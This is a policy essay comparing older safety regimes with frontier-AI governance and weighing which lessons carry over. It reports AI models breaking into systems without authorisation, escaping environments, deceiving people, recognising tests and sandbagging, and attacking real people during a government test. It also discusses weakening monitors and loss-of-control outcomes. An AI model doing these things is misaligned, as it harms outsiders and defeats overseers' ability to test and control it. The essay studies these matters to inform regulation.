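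For now, enforcement of everyday rules also lacks capacity. National regulators will do much of the work on high-risk uses such as hiring, but by March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight member states had told the European Commission about their single contact points for market surveillance. This looks more like American public health, where routine work and preparedness both lacked money, than a field where one took resources from the other. Crowding out at AI agencies is plausible, but the agencies are too new to have the staffing records that would test it.

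### Institutions that came before a disaster

The Netherlands rethought its flood defences after the 1953 flood, and American aviation set up the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST) after a run of fatal crashes. With frontier AI, governments began to act before any catastrophe. In 2023, 28 countries and the EU signed a declaration on its risks at Bletchley Park in England, and testing institutes and laws followed. This counts against the claim that governments always neglect dangers they have not experienced.

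AI is not the only exception. NASA started cataloguing large asteroids before any had hit a city, though on a small budget. Founding an office is much easier than giving it the means to do its job. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) assessed 24 countries and found most relatively well prepared in institutions and organisation, but weaker in testing, verification and accountability. Fewer than 30% (at most seven countries) had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

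The early start is also weak evidence of how these bodies will fare after ten years without a disaster. Supporters of flood defences can point to people who drowned, whereas supporters of AI institutes mostly have forecasts, which opponents can dismiss more easily. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that President Trump has called existential risk from AI a "hoax". The historical pattern of disasters leading to reform fits AI poorly so far, but AI safeguards may still erode as earlier safeguards did.

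Smaller incidents may supply some of the missing pressure. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face on their own. The EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, later cited that summer's cases of AI agents escaping their environments and deceiving people when arguing for an international agreement. A series of such incidents could keep the subject on the agenda without a disaster, but people can also get used to them, as the guards at Y-12 got used to alarms.

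### Laws take years and models change in months

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) observes that the best AI systems improve significantly from month to month, while a major law usually takes years. It reported in February 2026 that AI agents could reliably complete some coding tasks that would take a person half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. Agents have improved further since. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the industry took nearly five years to agree on what the commission's 2002 security order required. Even if the length of tasks AI could handle only tripled each year, it would grow 243-fold in five years, from half an hour to about three working weeks.

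Numerical thresholds can also go out of date. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) explains that EU law presumes a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. But developers can now make a model more capable by letting it compute for longer before it answers. This doesn't add to the training total, so the model could become more dangerous while staying below the threshold.

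Fast change also makes near misses less informative. CAST studied types of accident that had recurred for decades, but a new AI model may fail in a new way, as the 737 MAX did. Mengesha adds that older regimes learned to coordinate through decades of practice, which becomes infeasible as the potential harm grows and the time to respond shrinks.

But rapid development also produces evidence quickly. A company that releases several models a year can discover a faulty safeguard sooner than a company that builds one reactor a decade. Some legal duties also stay relevant longer because they aren't tied to a particular technology. A duty to write a safety case could apply to next year's AI models, whereas a list of required features might be obsolete before it took effect.

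### No record of losses

Insurers often describe the losses from rare events with a simple formula:

*X*(*t*) = *Z*₁ + *Z*₂ + … + *Z*ₙ

where *X*(*t*) is the total loss up to time *t*, *n* is the number of events so far and each *Z* is the loss from one event. To use the formula, an analyst has to know what counts as an event.

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) argues that frontier AI differs from most regulated hazards because analysts cannot list everything that might go wrong, let alone give each possibility a probability. With a new drug, by contrast, doctors may not know how often it will damage the liver, but they know what liver damage is and how to test for it.

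Insurers of terrorism risk already deal with part of this problem. In 2024 a federal programme asked them to estimate their losses from a car bomb that spread radioactive caesium-137 over Atlanta. The instructions specified the street corner, the weight of explosive and the wind direction, although nobody has carried out such an attack. Carpenter and colleagues want one team to write equally detailed AI scenarios and a second, independent team of underwriters to estimate how likely and how costly each would be. The teams would repeat the exercise regularly. This would identify overlooked dangers, and it could also calm people, because a frightening scenario that requires eight unlikely steps would get a low probability.

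This is a good answer to the complaint that nobody can plan for something that has never happened, but a weaker answer to the lack of numbers. In the Atlanta exercise, insurers had to estimate the losses from an attack, not its probability, and they could look up what the buildings were worth. They have no such records for estimating the losses from a model that escapes its developer's control.

Disagreement about the probability of catastrophe may matter less than not knowing how much a precaution reduces it. In van Dantzig's model, the best yearly chance of a flood is *rk*/(*aV*), where *a* measures how much protection each extra metre of dike gives. This doesn't depend on the chance of a flood before anyone builds a dike. Two engineers who disagreed a hundredfold about that starting chance, but both thought a dike was worth building, would choose the same final standard, and with *a* =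 3 their dikes would differ in height by only about 1.5 metres (ln 100 ÷ 3). But they could not do the calculation without *a*, and nobody knows the equivalent for AI, such as how much another month of testing reduces the risk. Bengio and colleagues note that computer scientists cannot yet give robust, quantifiable assurances that a system will avoid a particular harmful behaviour, though engineers in mature industries must often give assurances of this kind.

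Developers have started to publish some of the missing records. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, released in September 2026, came with six reports of unexpected or worrying behaviour from the previous six months. The scheme is voluntary, and six reports are far too few to estimate a rate, but outsiders could learn from them what a near miss looks like.

The lack of a common goal is harder to fix with better data. Engineers could argue about how high to build Dutch dikes because everyone wanted to keep the sea out. Governments, however, disagree about whether catastrophic AI risk is real, and several of them see AI mainly as a source of economic and strategic advantage.

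### A technology without clear boundaries

Offshore drilling takes place on rigs that inspectors can locate, while a small number of AI models now serve hospitals, banks, schools and much else. Bengio and colleagues warn that one flaw could cause failures in all of these places at once. It is also unclear which agency should respond. In one of Mengesha's examples, a cyberattack spreads until it compromises a biological laboratory's safety procedures. A cybersecurity agency, a health department and an AI regulator could each reasonably take responsibility or leave the problem to the others.

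A regulator can still limit its oversight to the companies that make the models. American and Chinese developers produced nearly 89% of the notable models released in 2024, so there are far fewer developers to oversee than users. Other proposals would control advanced chips, much as governments control uranium, because few companies can make them. Hatz reports that chips are harder to detect than uranium because they are not radioactive. Hatz adds that anyone who obtains a trained model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, can skip the training that needed most of the chips.

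Because AI is a general-purpose technology, a single regulator for all of it is unrealistic, but it is still possible to make a specific body responsible for catastrophic risk from frontier developers. It is also more important that regulators have authority beyond their usual jurisdiction. Insurance regulators missed one large company's swaps, but a gap in AI oversight could affect every sector that uses the same model.

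The comparison with biological risk has a similar weakness. A pathogen attacks bodies, which change slowly and have been studied by doctors for centuries. AI could do harm through computers, power grids, financial markets or politics, and nobody has studied all of these as possible targets of the same threat. Public health also has established reporting channels, laboratory standards and a treaty banning biological weapons, while reporting standards for AI are only beginning to appear. Laboratory workers have an immediate personal reason to follow safety rules, since an accident might infect them first, but AI developers do not.

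This is a strong argument against copying particular tools. Contact tracers in Lagos knew whom to visit, and the disease's incubation period determined when they could stop. A stolen model has no incubation period, and its copies may leave no trail to follow. But the objection hardly weakens Nigeria's organisational lesson, that a government can respond faster if it has already put practised staff under one manager.

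### Tests that a model may recognise

AI models may behave differently when someone is testing them, whereas measuring a dike doesn't change its height. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become better at telling tests from real use, and that some have deliberately underperformed in experiments.

Anthropic's audits of its model Claude Mythos 5.2 provide one measure of this, as cheema (2026) discusses in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. Using tools that read some of the model's internal activity, investigators found signs in 43% of the audit transcripts that the model had treated the situation as a test and let this influence a substantive choice. The figure for the earlier Claude Opus 5.5 was 36%. According to cheema, Anthropic barely estimates how this changed the model's behaviour, so readers can't tell how much to discount the results.

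Monitoring models in ordinary use is an alternative to testing them. Developers commonly have one AI system read another's actions and written reasoning and flag anything that looks wrong. But *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, finds that several of the properties that make this monitoring possible are weakening.

Regulators faced a similar problem with Volkswagen, which sold millions of diesel cars with software that recognised official emissions tests and cleaned the exhaust properly only during them. Engineers at West Virginia University helped expose the cheating by measuring exhaust on ordinary roads. Companies can also mislead without cheating so blatantly. Kierans and colleagues cite research that found "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge in Japan's nuclear industry before Fukushima, while formal compliance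 procedures continued as usual.

These precedents suggest using unannounced checks and comparing test results with real use. But people at Volkswagen had written the software, so investigators could question them, read their messages and prosecute them. An AI model can learn to behave differently during tests without anyone at its developer intending it. Both the developer and the regulator may then be fooled, and threatening the developer with prosecution won't uncover behavior it doesn't know about.

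Passing a test is much less reassuring if the model may have recognised it, although failing is as informative as before. Suppose half of all models are unsafe, an unsafe model misbehaves in 80% of the tests it does not recognise, and a safe model never misbehaves. If no model recognises tests, 17% of the models that pass are unsafe (0.1 ÷ 0.6). If unsafe models recognise three-quarters of tests and behave well in them, 44% of the models that pass are unsafe (0.4 ÷ 0.9).

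During a British government test in July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*, recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its justifications were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence even when a model's reasoning mentions a simulation, though developers may be tempted to excuse it on the grounds that the model thought nothing was real.

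### When there is no chance to reform

Congress could strengthen FEMA after Katrina, but no legislature could make such reforms if AI caused human extinction or permanently took control from people. Every historical case of regulation comes from a society that survived, so even a perfect record of recovery would be no evidence that people could recover from such an outcome.

Even very good prevention may not be enough if it has to work many times. If a safeguard has a 99% chance of stopping each serious failure, the chance that at least one of 100 independent failures gets through is 63% (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). Mengesha therefore wants governments to plan how to respond to failures as well as how to prevent them. Such plans help when people can still contain the failure, but not when nobody is left to carry them out.

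Compensation has the same limit, because nobody could collect it in the worst AI outcomes. The threat of a lawsuit would therefore deter developers only from risking smaller disasters. Kierans and colleagues use American nuclear law, which capped operators' liability at the maximum insurance available, as a model for encouraging AI developers to document their safety work. They acknowledge that an accident could cost more than victims could receive under the cap.

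NASA's asteroid search is somewhat encouraging. An impact by one of the largest asteroids could also be unrecoverable, and NASA found nearly all of them without waiting to learn from an impact. But astronomers can calculate where an asteroid will be in 50 years, and observing it doesn't change its course. There is no equally reliable way to make predictions about AI.

Most AI disasters would probably leave people able to respond. For those, the usual cycle of failure, inquiry and reform could still work, though only after terrible harm. A regulator that cannot tell in advance whether people could recover from a disaster has good reason to put more effort into prevention than the record of recoverable disasters would suggest. The World Internet Conference recommends testing for dangerous capabilities before deployment when the harm could be widespread and hard to reverse, with thresholds set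 in advance and a way to shut the system down.

### Developers' knowledge and competition between states

The expertise gap between regulators and companies may be wider in AI than in aviation, where regulators depended on Boeing's engineers, or in banking, where supervisors spent years checking banks' own risk models. Bengio and colleagues point out that training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, which few outsiders could spend to check a developer's claims.

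Regulators may not hear about an incident until the developer announces it. After the Hugging Face break-in, Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who helped write the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company's blog post.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) suggests how much data a regulator would need. The company searched about 141,000 records of its models at work and found three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outsiders' systems. A fourth incident was in records that the search had missed. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. All four incidents happened during security tests in which people had told the model that it had no internet access, although it did.

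This search resembles airlines' review of flight recordings, and was much larger than most regulators could organise. But the company was investigating itself. It noticed the missing records while collecting material for METR, an independent evaluator, which suggests that outside access can improve an investigation even before the outsiders read anything. A regulator with the power to demand such records would still need staff who could interpret them.

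Competition between governments is harder to overcome. A country that slows its own developers may fear that a rival will overtake it, which makes safety rules a question of national power as well as cost. Britain's bank regulator had to consider the competitiveness of the City of London, but it didn't have to worry that stricter capital rules would let a rival country dominate the world.

Rivals have sometimes cooperated anyway. Hatz describes research on American nuclear safety cooperation with Russia and China. It found that sharing complex safety technology required close technical work and a lot of trust, because each side risked revealing secrets. Another study in the review argues that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to limit the number of nuclear states. If that is right, a general agreement on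 AI is unlikely until the leading powers think restraint is in their own interest.

In July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to create a World AI Cooperation Organization. Finland and Norway are leading a separate initiative for an international body to monitor AI safety, with 20 other signatories and the EU's support. The United States, one of the two countries that build most of the leading models, opposes international regulation, so these efforts may produce useful standards that do not bind it.

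### Which lessons carry over

Lessons that depend on how people organise their work apply to frontier AI better than those that depend on measuring the hazard or having already lived through it.

| Lesson from the older fields | For frontier AI | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Routine duties can take attention from a tail risk | Survives as a warning | Small units now receive complaints, but there are few records to test it |
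| Give catastrophic risk a named owner and protected staff | Survives | It depends on organisation, not on the technology |
| Extend authority beyond the usual boundary | Survives and matters more | One model can serve many sectors, and companies use some models only internally |
| Plan and practise before a crisis | Survives, except for unrecoverable outcomes | There may be little time to improvise |
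| Build shared capacity through routine work | Weakens | Staff and powers transfer, but knowledge of causes may not |
| Learn from near misses | Weakens | New models can fail in new ways, and developers hold most of the records |
| Rely on inspections and stress tests | Weakens | A model may recognise a test, so a pass proves less than a failure |
| Build international rules on a shared interest in safety | Weakens | The leading states compete and disagree about the danger |
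| Set a numerical standard for the risk itself, as for Dutch dikes | Fails for now | Nobody can measure how much a safeguard reduces the risk |
| Reform after the first disaster | Fails for unrecoverable outcomes | Nobody would be able to carry out the reform |
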